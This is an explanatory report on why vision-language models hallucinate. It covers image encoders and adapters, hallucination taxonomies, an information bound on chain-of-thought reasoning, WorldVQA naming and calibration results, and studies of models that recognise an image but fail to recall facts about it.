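# Hallucination in vision-language models: missing knowledge, and what better reasoning can and cannot fix

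## How a vision-language model answers a question about an image, and what counts as hallucination

A vision-language model is an artificial intelligence system that takes images and text as input and writes text. The first such systems, the image-captioning programs of the 2010s, did little more than write short descriptions of photographs. Current models, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, can also answer open questions about images and read charts and scanned documents. But a model may describe a dog in a picture that contains no dog, or give a building the wrong name, as fluently as when it is right. Researchers call such statements hallucinations, the same term they use for fabrications by text-only language models.

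A user shows a vision-language model a photograph of the Perito Moreno Glacier, a wall of blue-white ice at the edge of a lake in southern Argentina, and asks, "In which country is this?" The answer, "Argentina", appears nowhere in the picture. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) uses this glacier to illustrate its study of how models recall facts about pictured things.

### From pixels to words

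Most vision-language models have a vision encoder, an adapter, and a language model called the backbone, which was usually trained on text first. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Xue et al., 2024) compares the backbone to a computer's central processing unit, with the other two parts preparing its input.

The encoder turns the photograph into lists of numbers called vectors. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), an introductory book, describes the usual method. The encoder cuts the image into small squares, for instance 16 by 16 pixels, flattens each square into a row of numbers, and multiplies that row by a learned matrix to get a vector. A transformer, the same type of neural network that underlies language models, then revises each vector using all the others, so that the vector for one patch of ice also reflects the water below it and the mountains behind.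 Developers seldom train the encoder from scratch. Many start from a relative of CLIP, which OpenAI trained in 2021 on 400 million pairs of images and captions, moving each image's vector closer to the vector of its own caption and further from those of other captions. An encoder trained this way learns to distinguish the things that captions mention. If few captions named the glacier in the photograph, training did little to help the encoder tell it from other glaciers.

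The adapter converts the encoder's vectors into a form the backbone can use, because they differ from the backbone's word vectors in size and meaning. In Qwen3-VL, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025), the adapter is a small two-layer network. It compresses each two-by-two block of image vectors into one vector of the size the backbone expects, called a visual token. At 16 pixels per patch, a photograph of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels would yield 4,096 patches and 1,024 visual tokens. Alibaba's Qwen team first trained only the adapter, on about 67 billion tokens of captioned images, visual knowledge collections and pictures of text. It then trained the encoder, adapter and backbone together on roughly two trillion more tokens.

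The visual tokens then enter the backbone's context like the vectors of any other tokens, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains for the earlier Qwen2.5-VL. The backbone receives about a thousand vectors from the photograph, then a handful from the question "In which country is this?", and processes them as one sequence.

It writes the reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. If I is the image, q the question and y₁ to yₙ the tokens of the reply, the model assigns the whole reply the probability

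p(y₁, …, yₙ | I, q) = p(y₁ | I, q) × p(y₂ | I, q, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | I, q, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

At each step, the backbone assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks the most likely token, or samples one at random according to these probabilities, and adds it to the context for the next step. Nothing in this procedure checks the token against a reference source such as an atlas. If the backbone gives "Argentina" a probability of 0.6 and "Chile" 0.3, sampling produces "Chile" about three times in ten, and the reader sees only the country name, not its probability.

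Venhoff and colleagues distinguish adapter models from cross-attention models, whose backbone receives the encoder's output through extra layers instead of in its input sequence, and from native models, which learn from images and text together from the start. A native model can still have an encoder. Qwen3.5, according to *Qwen-VLA* (2026), is natively multimodal and uses a vision transformer to produce its visual tokens. Some developers remove the encoder and pass the image patches almost raw to the language model. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, project that such models catch up with the usual design at around 10²² arithmetic operations of training, roughly a thousandth of what a recent flagship model takes. They project that this happens later for captioning and reading text than for science diagrams. They also point out that the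 training error in their models is calculated only on text tokens, so the visual tokens improve only when the text draws on them. For example, a model trained this way learns what a glacier looks like only to the extent that this helps it predict words.

### What the answer requires

Three conditions must hold for the model to write "Argentina" on good grounds. The vectors have to preserve the relevant features, such as the shape of the ice front and its setting. Something in the model has to link those features to the name Perito Moreno. And the model has to retrieve the fact that Perito Moreno is in Argentina.

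Researchers usually divide answering a question about an image into two steps. Venhoff and colleagues call these "hops": the model forms a representation of the thing in the picture, then recalls facts about it. They trace many failures to the first hop finishing too late in the backbone's layers. Min, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, similarly divide the task into recognition and recall, but one of their examples is a reason to split recognition further, into detecting an object and identifying it. Given an aerial photograph of Syracuse University, one chain of reasoning mentions red-brick buildings and a large white domed stadium, but concludes that this is probably the University of Northern Iowa. Another identifies the same stadium as the Carrier Dome and therefore reaches the correct answer.

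The recall step can also fail in two ways. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) call a fact unknown if the model gets it wrong even when the question names the thing pictured, and unrecallable if the model gets it right only when given the name. They also divide recognition failures into those where the picture is too degraded to identify and those where the model does not recognise a thing in a clear picture. They warn that these labels summarise a model's behaviour under controlled tests and do not prove what caused any particular error.

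A model can sometimes answer without naming what the image shows. *Where on Earth?* (2025), a benchmark for working out where a photograph was taken, includes a rural scene with four countries to choose from. GPT-4o chose Chile based on the trees and the style of fencing, but chose Argentina when it had web access. Similar clues would help a model narrow down the glacier's location. Ice, lake and forest suggest Patagonia, but Argentina and Chile share Patagonia, so the model needs the glacier's name to decide between them.

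### Three kinds of hallucination

A hallucination is a statement that the model presents as true but that the image or the facts contradict or do not support. Saying "I cannot tell which glacier this is" is not a hallucination, and neither is leaving something out. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* that people judging descriptions mind a missing object less than a false one, and that research has therefore concentrated on false objects.

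A model can describe something that is not in the glacier photograph, such as a red tour boat passing in front of the ice when the lake is empty. Wrong colours, counts and positions are the same kind of error, since anyone with the photograph can catch them. Examples from Liu and colleagues include a model adding a laptop and a small dog to a scene, and placing a bicycle in front of a man when it was somewhere else.

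A model can also misname what is in an image. For example, it might say "This is Grey Glacier, in Chile" when the photograph shows a different glacier, even though Grey Glacier is in Chile. Vo and colleagues report a real case in which a model mistook a picture of Mukden Palace, in the Chinese city of Shenyang, for the Forbidden City and placed it in Beijing.

A model can also name the thing correctly but get a fact about it wrong, as in "This is the Perito Moreno Glacier, in Chile." In another of Vo and colleagues' cases, a model confirmed that an insect was a pale tussock moth but gave its native range as the East Coast of North America, when the moth is native to Europe and Asia.

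The last two glacier sentences give the same country, so anyone who grades only the country cannot tell a naming error from a factual one. They would also mark "This is Upsala Glacier, in Argentina" as correct, although it names the wrong glacier.

Surveys of the field classify hallucinations differently, using a distinction from work on text. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) separates factuality hallucinations, which conflict with knowledge of the world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which conflict with the model's input. As an example of the second kind, *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a summary stating that the US drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article reported that the regulator approved it in 2019. In a vision-language model, the image takes the place of the article. *A Survey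 of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) keeps both categories, calling a reply unfaithful if it conflicts with the image and non-factual if it conflicts with established knowledge.

Bai and colleagues and Liu and colleagues use a narrower definition, in which hallucination in these models is a mismatch with the image. If a model names a glacier correctly but places it in the wrong country, the error barely counts under this definition, because the image shows no border. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes the broad and narrow definitions and covers both. The broad definition is more useful for studying missing knowledge, because the narrow one excludes many of the errors that missing knowledge would produce.

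The line between faithfulness and factuality errors is blurry when a model misnames what an image shows. The survey by Chen and colleagues files apples described as peaches under faithfulness, but the Louvre described as the Egyptian pyramids under factuality. Bai and colleagues would put any wrong category under mismatch with the image. Yet both examples require the model to name something from its appearance, and the main difference seems to be how many people can do so. *HalluScope* (2026), a scheme for labelling errors, sorts them by whether one can verify the mistake directly from the image. A guide who works in Patagonia could do that for Perito Moreno, but most people would have to look it up. *A comprehensive taxonomy* takes the many overlapping schemes, already present in text-only work, as a sign that the field has not settled its categories. These labels record what a false statement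 conflicts with but don't explain why the model made it.

### Knowledge, thinking and rewards

A model's internal knowledge is what it has stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, rather than what it reads in the prompt, the image or a search result. The backbone can learn where Perito Moreno is from text, before it has processed any images. Visual knowledge is the part of internal knowledge that ties an appearance to a name, and it has to come from images paired with words. For Qwen3-VL, the developers assembled training data around named animals, plants, landmarks and foods. A fact is encoded if the model can reproduce it in a context like the one it had in training, and recall means producing an encoded fact in answer to a question. *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues, 2025) describes a gap between encoding and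 recall that it calls linking failure. The model can name what the image shows, such as Stonehenge in the paper's opening example, and answers correctly when the question contains that name, but fails when it has to identify the subject from the image.

A chain of thought is text that the model writes before its final answer, and researchers call writing it "thinking". The backbone still predicts one token after another, as in the formula above, but the context now includes the chain. Once the chain contains "this looks like the Perito Moreno Glacier", a text-only model could answer the rest of the question. A wrong name stays in the context too. Unless the model can use tools such as a search engine, it has only the image, the prompt and its weights to draw on when writing the chain. A reasoning model is one that developers have trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long chains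 of thought, sometimes thousands of tokens.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to the same question, a grader gives each one a score, called the reward, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Supervised fine-tuning instead trains the model to imitate a finished answer. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. If the correct answer is "Argentina", a response that concludes "Chile" gets 0 instead of 1, whatever its chain of thought contained. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, compares each response's reward with those of the other responses to the same question. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model, trained to predict which responses people prefer, gives the score.

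### Four explanations for a wrong answer

If a model receives the photograph and answers "Chile", whether more reasoning would have helped depends on why it went wrong. There are four main explanations. The model may lack the knowledge because training never linked the glacier's appearance to its name, or the name to Argentina, in which case longer reasoning has nothing to draw on. The model may have the knowledge in its weights and be able to use it when a user types the glacier's name, but fail to retrieve it from the image. It may neglect the image and follow the language prior, which is the answer that the text alone makes likely. Or training may have taught it to guess, because a guess sometimes earns a reward and "I don't know" never does.

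## The view that the model never learned what the image shows

On this view, a large share of hallucinations occur because the model never learned what the image shows. If the training data contained almost no captioned photographs of the Perito Moreno glacier, the model could write thousands of tokens about crevasses and meltwater and still not identify the country as Argentina. *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how a model shown a rare species or a complex medical X-ray beyond its stored knowledge tends to give a confident wrong answer when it should respond "I don't know".

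The argument against longer reasoning goes as follows:

1. Many hallucinations concern an association the model does not hold, such as the link between a glacier's appearance and its name.
2. The model computes its chain of thought from the image, the prompt and its weights.
3. A chain computed from these adds no information about the answer beyond what they already contain.
4. So longer reasoning cannot correct those hallucinations.

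The chain of reasoning comes from the image, the prompt and the weights by construction, at least in a model without tools. The claim about information follows from a short calculation. Whether many hallucinations come from missing associations is an empirical question, and the evidence on it is less clear than the mathematics.

### The information bound

Let X be the input (the image and the question), W the weights, C the chain of thought and Y the correct answer. Information theory measures uncertainty about Y by its entropy H, in bits. Four equally likely answers amount to two bits, and certainty to zero. The mutual information I(Y; C | X, W) is the amount by which reading C reduces the uncertainty of someone who already has X and W:

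I(Y; C | X, W) = H(Y | X, W) − H(Y | X, W, C).

C depends only on X, W and the random draws that pick its tokens, and those draws have nothing to do with glaciers. Given X and W, the chain therefore has the same distribution whichever answer is correct, so that p(C | X, W, Y) = p(C | X, W), and

I(Y; C | X, W) = 0.

In *Probe Before You Preach*, Xu and Yu (2026) state the same result for language models that diagnose pupils' mistakes in algebra. A pupil who gives −4 for (−2)² may have squared the 2 and then put the minus sign back, or may have multiplied −2 by 2. Both mistakes give −4, so a model can write about that answer at length without finding out which one the pupil made. Asking the pupil for (−3)² would help, because the same two mistakes give different answers, −9 and −6.

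Xu and Yu also derive a limit on accuracy, which also applies to the photograph. Suppose the image and the weights narrow the scene down to four equally likely glaciers: Perito Moreno, Upsala, Spegazzini and Grey. No method using only X and W can then name the right one more than a quarter of the time on average, however many tokens it writes first.

The photograph has only one correct answer, but a model can still be uncertain about it because names are conventions. Nothing in the ice determines that people call it Perito Moreno, after an Argentine explorer, so no amount of work on the pixels can produce the name unless something in the weights already connects it to the glacier's appearance. In arithmetic, by contrast, the question determines the answer. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) classifies tasks by this difference. It defines a task's reliability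 ceiling as I(X; Y) / H(Y), the fraction of the uncertainty about the answer that the input can remove, and proves that no model of any size can exceed it. The ceiling is 1 for proofs and sums and lower for factual questions, where it rises if someone supplies the missing context, for example by retrieving a document. Majumdar treats the weights as fixed and counts world knowledge as something outside the prompt. A trained model has absorbed part of that knowledge, so the version of the ceiling for hallucination has to condition on W as well as X.

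The equation stops applying once outside information enters the chain, such as a search result or a tool's crop of the original photograph that shows detail too fine for the first set of visual tokens to preserve.

### What thinking can still do

The bound describes an ideal reader who works out everything that X and W imply. A model that answers at once works out much less. The digits in 347 × 612 already determine the product, 212,364, yet most people need to write down intermediate steps to find it. Those steps help even though they contain no new information in the technical sense. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) argues that classical information theory misses this because it assumes observers with unlimited computing power, and proposes a measure of what a limited observer can learn. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not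 Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, keep the classical ceiling but make the compatible point that, with finite resources, different search procedures make different parts of the same information accessible.

So thinking can still raise a model's score when I(Y; C | X, W) = 0, but any gain comes from better use of the information already in X and W. In the glacier example, three of the four candidates are in Argentina. A model that lists the candidates and counts how many are in each country can answer the country question correctly three times in four, although it still cannot tell which glacier the image shows.

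Min and colleagues report a case in which a model reached the answer through a clue. Given an aerial picture of the Dead Sea, Qwen3.5-9B relied on the lake's outline and answered that it was the Sea of Galilee. A version they had trained to look for telling details identified the rectangular pools at the southern end as evaporation ponds and used them to identify the Dead Sea. The picture showed the ponds, and the link between them and the Dead Sea was in the weights.

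Min and colleagues estimated how often a picture offers such a clue, using WorldVQA, a benchmark of naming questions. They had one strong model propose visible details that point to the answer, and kept only those from which a second model could recall the name without the picture. At least one clue survived for 30.4% of the questions. Before any extra training, Qwen3.5-9B answered 30.3% of these questions correctly, against 16.3% of the others. For the remaining 70% or so, either the picture had no such detail to reason from or the procedure failed to find it, and the model mostly has to recognise the thing directly.

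Min and colleagues also inserted clues by hand into reasoning chains that were heading for a wrong answer, which raised accuracy by 13.3 points. A stronger model had written the clues after being given the correct answer. In the terms of the equation, the experimenters added information from outside, so the gain can't be credited to better reasoning alone.

*Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) compares the two kinds of help in small reasoning models. Asking a model to reconsider did not reliably get it past points where it seemed to lack knowledge, while relevant outside information often did. The gain depended strongly on how relevant the information was, so longer output or random hints could not explain the difference. These points were also much more common in scientific questions than in mathematical ones, as expected if mathematics depends less on stored facts.

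### What WorldVQA measures

In *WorldVQA*, Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2026) at Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, set out to measure how much of the visual world a model can name. The benchmark has 3,500 images, each with a question that asks what something is. The answers include a bird (the chestnut shortwing), a landmark (the Cape of Good Hope), a video game character (Bayle the Dread) and the exact model of a phone. Nearly two thirds of the questions are in English and the rest are in Chinese.

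Zhou and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks such as SimpleVQA do not separate failures to recognise a thing from failures to recall a fact about it. WorldVQA tests only whether a model can name what the image shows, and the name must be specific, so "dog" is wrong for a picture of a Bichon Frise. The annotators left out any question that requires reading text in the image, doing arithmetic or combining several facts, and they rejected pictures with labels or watermarks.

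The team also compared every image with LAION and Common Crawl, two very large public collections, and replaced near-duplicates with new video frames. A model therefore has to recognise the thing itself instead of relying on a memorised photograph. Gemini 3 Pro checked whether each image supported its answer, and an annotator who had not seen the answer tried the question. An automatic judge graded the models' replies, and people rechecked 160 of its decisions and disagreed with three.

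Kimi's announcement of the benchmark, *Introducing WorldVQA*, lists how often each model was right and how often it declined to answer. Subtracting both percentages from 100 gives the share of wrong answers.

| Model | Correct (%) | Not attempted (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.4 | 0.6 | 52.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 46.3 | 2.1 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36.8 | 3.4 | 59.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.0 | 5.4 | 66.6 |
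| GPT-5.1 | 24.5 | 16.3 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 23.5 | 0.0 | 76.5 |

These totals leave out pictures of people, because the closed models often refuse to identify them. GPT-5.2 named more things correctly than its predecessor GPT-5.1 but also gave more wrong answers, since it declined to answer less often. GPT-5.1 was not especially good at choosing which questions to answer, though, as it was right on 29.3% of those it attempted.

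The last column includes more than confident falsehoods. The judge marks a true answer wrong if it is too general, such as calling a freesia "a flower". It also marks a hedged reply wrong, such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's B" when B is incorrect. Zhou and colleagues report that models often use general terms instead of specific names for plants, animals and cultural objects, but they give no count. The prompt discouraged this by asking for "as much detail as possible". The 52% for Gemini 3 Pro is best taken as an upper limit on how often it confidently gave a false name.

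The weakest categories vary more between models than the paper's summary suggests, which singles out nature and culture. Nature is the lowest category for Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2, but Claude Opus 4.5 did worst on entertainment, and Qwen3-VL-235B did better on nature than it did overall. Almost every model does well on sports, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to heavy coverage on the web. A general weakness in vision would probably produce gaps in the same categories for every model, so these gaps look more like the result of differences in training data.

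### How sure the models were

In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues asked five models for a best guess and a confidence between 0 and 100. They grouped the answers into bins by stated confidence and calculated the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|,

where Bₘ is a bin, N the total number of answers, acc the share of correct answers in the bin and conf the average confidence there. If a model claims 95% confidence throughout and gets half its answers right, its error is 45 points. They also measured a slope, which is 1 when accuracy rises in step with confidence and close to 0 when confidence carries almost no signal.

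Every model was badly overconfident. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest error, at 37.9 points with a slope of 0.550, followed by GPT-5.1 at 42.3 and Gemini 3 Pro at 44.0. Gemini 3 Pro gave a confidence of at least 95% in more than 85% of cases.

The experiment offers only an indirect comparison of answers with and without thinking. Two of the five models are versions of Qwen3-VL-235B, Instruct and Thinking. The Thinking version has a somewhat lower error (64.8 points against 69.0) and almost the same slope (0.261 against 0.252). But the two versions were trained separately, and the paper gives no accuracy for the Thinking version, so its lower error could come from more correct answers or just from more modest claims. A proper test would run one model on the same questions with thinking switched on and off. Zhou and colleagues say they have not fully measured how reinforcement learning affects this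 kind of calibration.

Missing knowledge can explain why a model fails to produce the right name, but not why it produces a wrong one instead of answering that it doesn't know. Gemini 3 Pro gave that answer on fewer than 1% of questions. Zhou and colleagues suspect that training contains too few examples of uncertainty and favours assertive answers, which is close to the theory that training rewards guessing.

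### Why the scores are low by design

Before finalising the benchmark, Moonshot tested all candidate questions on five leading models (not named in the paper). It discarded every question that all five answered correctly, then randomly removed some of the easier remaining ones. In the finished set, 31% of questions are "easy", 41% are "medium" (one or two of the five models answered correctly) and 28% are "hard" (none did).

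These proportions largely determine how the five screening models score. If "easy" covers the questions that three or four of them answered correctly (the published cut-offs leave three unassigned), and the models answer as they did during screening, their average on the finished set has to fall between about 27% and 41%, even if they could name nearly everything in an ordinary photo album. The paper does not report how many questions it discarded, so readers cannot calculate a score for an unfiltered sample. Zhou and colleagues say they filtered the questions to leave room for future models to improve. Because of this filter, "no model reached 50%" reflects the difficulty of the test more than the extent of the models' visual ignorance. The results still show that leading models get many clear pictures of nameable things wrong, and that models differ a great deal in how many they miss.

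Moonshot's interest in the outcome is another reason for caution. It used GPT and Kimi models to suggest additional things to include, and Gemini 3 Pro to check the images. Either step could have biased the set towards things those models recognise, and Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 rank first and second. This doesn't prove bias, since GPT models also helped with the selection and score poorly.

The *Seed2.0* page from ByteDance, a competitor of Moonshot, provides a partial check on Moonshot's results, though it has no figure for any Kimi model. It lists 46.5% for Gemini 3 Flash and 44.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, close to Moonshot's result for Gemini 3 Pro, and 30.2% for GPT-5.4, a little above Moonshot's result for GPT-5.2. ByteDance's own Seed2.0 Pro scores 49.9%, and its smaller Seed2.0 Lite rose from 44.0% in February 2026 to 50.2% after an upgrade in April.

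### Later models reason alike but differ in what they can name

*Kimi K3* (Kimi, 2026) reports newer scores, published in July 2026, on a variant called WorldVQA ForceAnswer. The name suggests that models are not allowed to decline to answer, so these scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. The announcement also reports results on MMMU-Pro, a set of expert-level academic questions about images, and MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with figures.

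| Model | MMMU-Pro (%) | MathVision (%) | WorldVQA ForceAnswer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 81.2 | 94.8 | 56.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 81.6 | 94.3 | 51.0 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 83.0 | 95.8 | 41.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9 | 86.7 | 39.1 |
| GPT 5.5 | 81.2 | 92.2 | 38.5 |

Claude Fable 5 passes the 50% mark that no model reached in January, but it still gets more than four questions in ten wrong. The five models are within about four points of each other on MMMU-Pro but 18 points apart on naming. If skill at reasoning about images supplied names, GPT 5.6 Sol should have come first on naming, because it has the best results on both reasoning tests. Instead, it trails Claude Fable 5 by 15 points. Moonshot ran these models at high or maximum reasoning effort, so too little reasoning is unlikely to explain the gap.

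This is fairly good evidence that naming depends on something other than reasoning ability, and stored visual knowledge is the obvious candidate. But it isn't conclusive, because the models come from different companies and differ in their encoders, their training data and how readily they give a specific name. Any of these differences could contribute to the gap.

### Rare things

If ignorance is the cause, models should do worst on things that seldom appear in training data. To test this, Zhou and colleagues looked up each answer's frequency in the vocabulary of MetaCLIP, an open reconstruction of the kind of data used to train CLIP. The easy questions, and those that all five screening models answered, were mostly about very common things. In most categories, medium questions involved rarer names and hard questions rarer ones still, though this trend was weaker for brands and people. They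 conclude that the questions are hard because the models lack knowledge, not because the pictures are unclear, and they recommend more diverse training data.

The theory predicts this correlation, but the correlation alone does not establish that the knowledge is missing. Word frequency is only a proxy for how often a model was trained on pictures of a thing together with its name. For example, one of the benchmark's answers is the Japanese film *Your Name*, whose title consists of two extremely common words. Rare things can also be harder to tell apart. A model might confuse a chestnut shortwing with other small birds that resemble it, even after training on plenty of captions. A rare name may also be stored so weakly in the weights that the model seldom produces it, in which case the errors would come from poor recall rather than missing knowledge.

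Systems that can look things up also do worse on rare subjects. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) tested two of these systems on ViQuAE, a set of questions about things shown only in a picture. The better one answered 74.3% correctly when the subject's Wikipedia page had more than 10,000 views a month, and 41.2% when it had fewer than 100. Among 1,200 failures, 26% concerned things missing from the reference collection. Obscure subjects are poorly documented everywhere, so a drop in accuracy on them does not by itself show that the gap is in the model's weights.

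### A wrong name does not prove ignorance

WorldVQA treats a model's failure to name what an image shows as a gap in what the model has memorised. Research on text-only models gives reason to doubt that inference. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that when a model's most likely answer is wrong, the correct answer may still be among its less likely ones, and that reinforcement learning can make the correct answer the usual one without teaching the model the fact.

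Results from Min and colleagues suggest that something similar happens with images. They asked Qwen3.5-9B to identify what 2,264 pictures show, eight times each. It named 693 (31%) correctly every time, but its average accuracy was about 43%. The remaining 12 points must come from pictures it named correctly only some of the time. It got each of these right at most seven times out of eight, so they make up at least 14% of the set. A benchmark that records one answer per picture would count many of them as missing knowledge.

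Min and colleagues infer that the model has the knowledge it needs whenever at least one of eight attempts succeeds. That threshold seems too low. A model that has narrowed a photograph down to four Patagonian glaciers and picks one at random will be right in about two of eight attempts, even though it doesn't know which of the four is shown. Seven successes would be hard to attribute to luck, but one or two could come from either luck or knowledge.

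They also respond to WorldVQA's interpretation. Their training method, which rewards a model for spotting telling details, raised accuracy even though nothing shown in the test pictures had appeared in the training pictures, so the improvement cannot come from newly memorised names. They conclude that the models had knowledge they were not using, and that wider training data and better reasoning are complementary. The gain was small, however. On WorldVQA's English questions, Qwen3.5-9B went from 20.5% to 22.3%, still failing to answer more than three quarters of them correctly. The model may lack the knowledge to answer the rest, or it may have knowledge that this method fails to draw out.

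Min and colleagues gave the ViQuAE questions to four models that think before answering. In 76.3% of the wrong answers, the model had mistaken the thing in the picture for something else. When the researchers replaced the picture with the thing's name, the models answered 84.9% of those questions correctly. In those cases the models could recall the fact once they had the name, so the failure was in getting from the picture to the name.

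Providing the name does not always help so much. *Beyond Entity Recognition* (2026) reports that doing so improved results by about 39% on one type of question, but by only about 1% on questions that depend on visual details from a separate picture of the same thing. The authors think this is because such details are often recorded in images but seldom written down. For example, a model could be trained on a lot of text about the Perito Moreno glacier without learning much about what its far side looks like.

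## The view that the knowledge is stored but the image does not reach it

Some hallucinations may be linking failures, in which a model recognises what is in an image but does not retrieve the facts it has stored about it. For example, a model might recognise the Perito Moreno Glacier in a photograph but answer "Chile" when asked which country it is in, even though it would answer "Argentina" if the question named the glacier.

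The argument against longer reasoning depends on an association being missing, so it applies to fewer hallucinations if many of them are of this kind. A chain of thought that starts by naming the glacier might be enough for the model to answer correctly.

### Models that name the picture but miss the fact

To isolate linking failure, an experiment has to rule out the other reasons for a wrong answer. Ashok and colleagues did this with pictures that each showed a single everyday object, animal, dish, landmark or handwritten digit. For all but the digits, they had a language model write short factual questions, such as "In which country is Machu Picchu located?" Each question had a second version that replaced the name with a reference to the image. For the digits, the two versions were sums such as "5 + 17 =" and "the digit in the image + 17 =".

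They kept a question for a given model only if it passed three checks:

1. The model named the thing in the picture correctly.
2. It answered correctly when it had both the picture and the version of the question that contains the name.
3. It failed the version without the name when the picture was blank or random noise, so the wording alone did not give the answer away.

On average, about 790 questions per model and dataset remained. The seven models answered 84.7% correctly when the question gave the name and the picture was uninformative, but 42.05% when they had the real picture and no name. For the digits, accuracy fell from 98.66% to 31.28%, although the models had identified every digit and could do the sums.

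The checks widen this gap. The second keeps only questions that the model answered correctly in the wording with the name, and the third removes questions that it could have guessed correctly in the other wording. Both are reasonable ways to isolate linking failure, but they mean that the 42.05% figure does not describe ordinary questions about pictures. The models are also old. Five combine language models from 2023 with image encoders, and the other two are GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, from 2024.

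Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, filtered less strictly and found a smaller gap. Their dataset, PopVQA, has 15,395 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, paintings and brand logos. A model first had to name the subject of a picture, then answer questions about it in both forms, such as "Who is the spouse of Robin Williams?" and the same question about "the subject of this image". LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model, scored 45.3% with names and 27.6% with pictures. The larger LLaVA-1.6-34B dropped from 65.6% to 53.4%, and Qwen2-VL only from 47.6% to 43.3%.

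When the question asked for someone's spouse, parent or child, a common mistake was to give the name of the person in the picture. The model had apparently identified the person but not gone on to recall the relative. In other cases the picture helped, for instance when an athlete's national team shirt suggested the language they spoke. On paintings, Qwen2-VL scored 44.5% with the picture and 27.6% with the title. Clues like these offset part of the loss from linking failure, so the overall gap may understate that loss.

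### How a backbone looks up a fact from a name

The backbone of LLaVA-1.5-7B is a stack of 32 layers, each with two parts. Attention brings information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each vector separately. Each part adds its output to the vector, which then passes to the next layer. The layers run in a fixed order, so a vector that has reached layer 20 can't go back through layer 5.

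Much of what researchers know about where this stack stores facts comes from text-only models. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) studied prompts such as "The Space Needle is located in the city of", which GPT completes with "Seattle". It traced such facts to MLPs in the middle layers and showed that changing the weights there could change the facts. Venhoff and colleagues place the lookup earlier. In their account, MLPs in the early layers add associated facts, including "Argentina", to the vectors for the words "Perito Moreno Glacier". In later layers, attention at the last token of the prompt picks out the fact the question asks for.

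This pattern may not hold for every backbone. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed that early MLPs are important in GPT-type models, but found that facts are concentrated more in attention in Qwen-type models.

A photograph of the glacier gives the early MLPs no word vectors to work on. Venhoff and colleagues compared visual tokens with word vectors in three LLaVA models, using cosine similarity, which is 0 for vectors at right angles and 1 for vectors pointing the same way. The average absolute similarity was only 0.06 to 0.08. Visual tokens come to resemble words only slowly as they move up through the backbone. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) compared how three models represent images and texts carrying the same information, and found that the representations became similar only in the later layers.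 The vectors may therefore come to represent "Perito Moreno Glacier" only after they have passed the layers that would have added "Argentina".

Cohen and colleagues tested when a subject's identity leaves the visual tokens. They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on a picture of one subject and, at a chosen layer, replaced the visual tokens' vectors with those from a picture of another. If the model then named the second subject, the identity of the first had not yet passed to the rest of the sequence in a lasting way. When the pictures were of different kinds, such as a basketball player and a company logo, the model named the second subject every time for swaps at any layer up to 14. It usually named the first subject only when the swap came at about layer 20 or later. That leaves about a dozen layers for retrieving a fact about the subject, such as a spouse or country.

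### Fourteen models and their backbones

Venhoff and colleagues built a benchmark of 15,000 questions about images from Wikipedia to measure how much is lost between a backbone and its vision-language model. GPT-4.1 wrote the questions without naming the subject. Each vision-language model first had to identify the subject, and the researchers discarded the question if it could not. The model's backbone received the subject's name and the same question as text. The researchers continued until each model and its backbone had answered 1,000 valid questions. Native models have no separate backbone, so their text score presumably comes from the same model.

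| Model | Type | Name in text (%) | Picture (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | Adapter | 41 | 23 |
| LLaVA-NEXT-8B | Adapter | 41 | 24 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Adapter | 30 | 19 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Adapter | 44 | 28 |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | Adapter | 68 | 56 |
| Pixtral-12B | Adapter | 41 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Adapter | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Adapter | 49 | 53 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | Cross-attention | 36 | 31 |
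| Llama 4 Maverick | Native | 75 | 71 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Native | 66 | 63 |
| GPT-4o | Native | 77 | 73 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Native | 46 | 46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Native | 40 | 40 |

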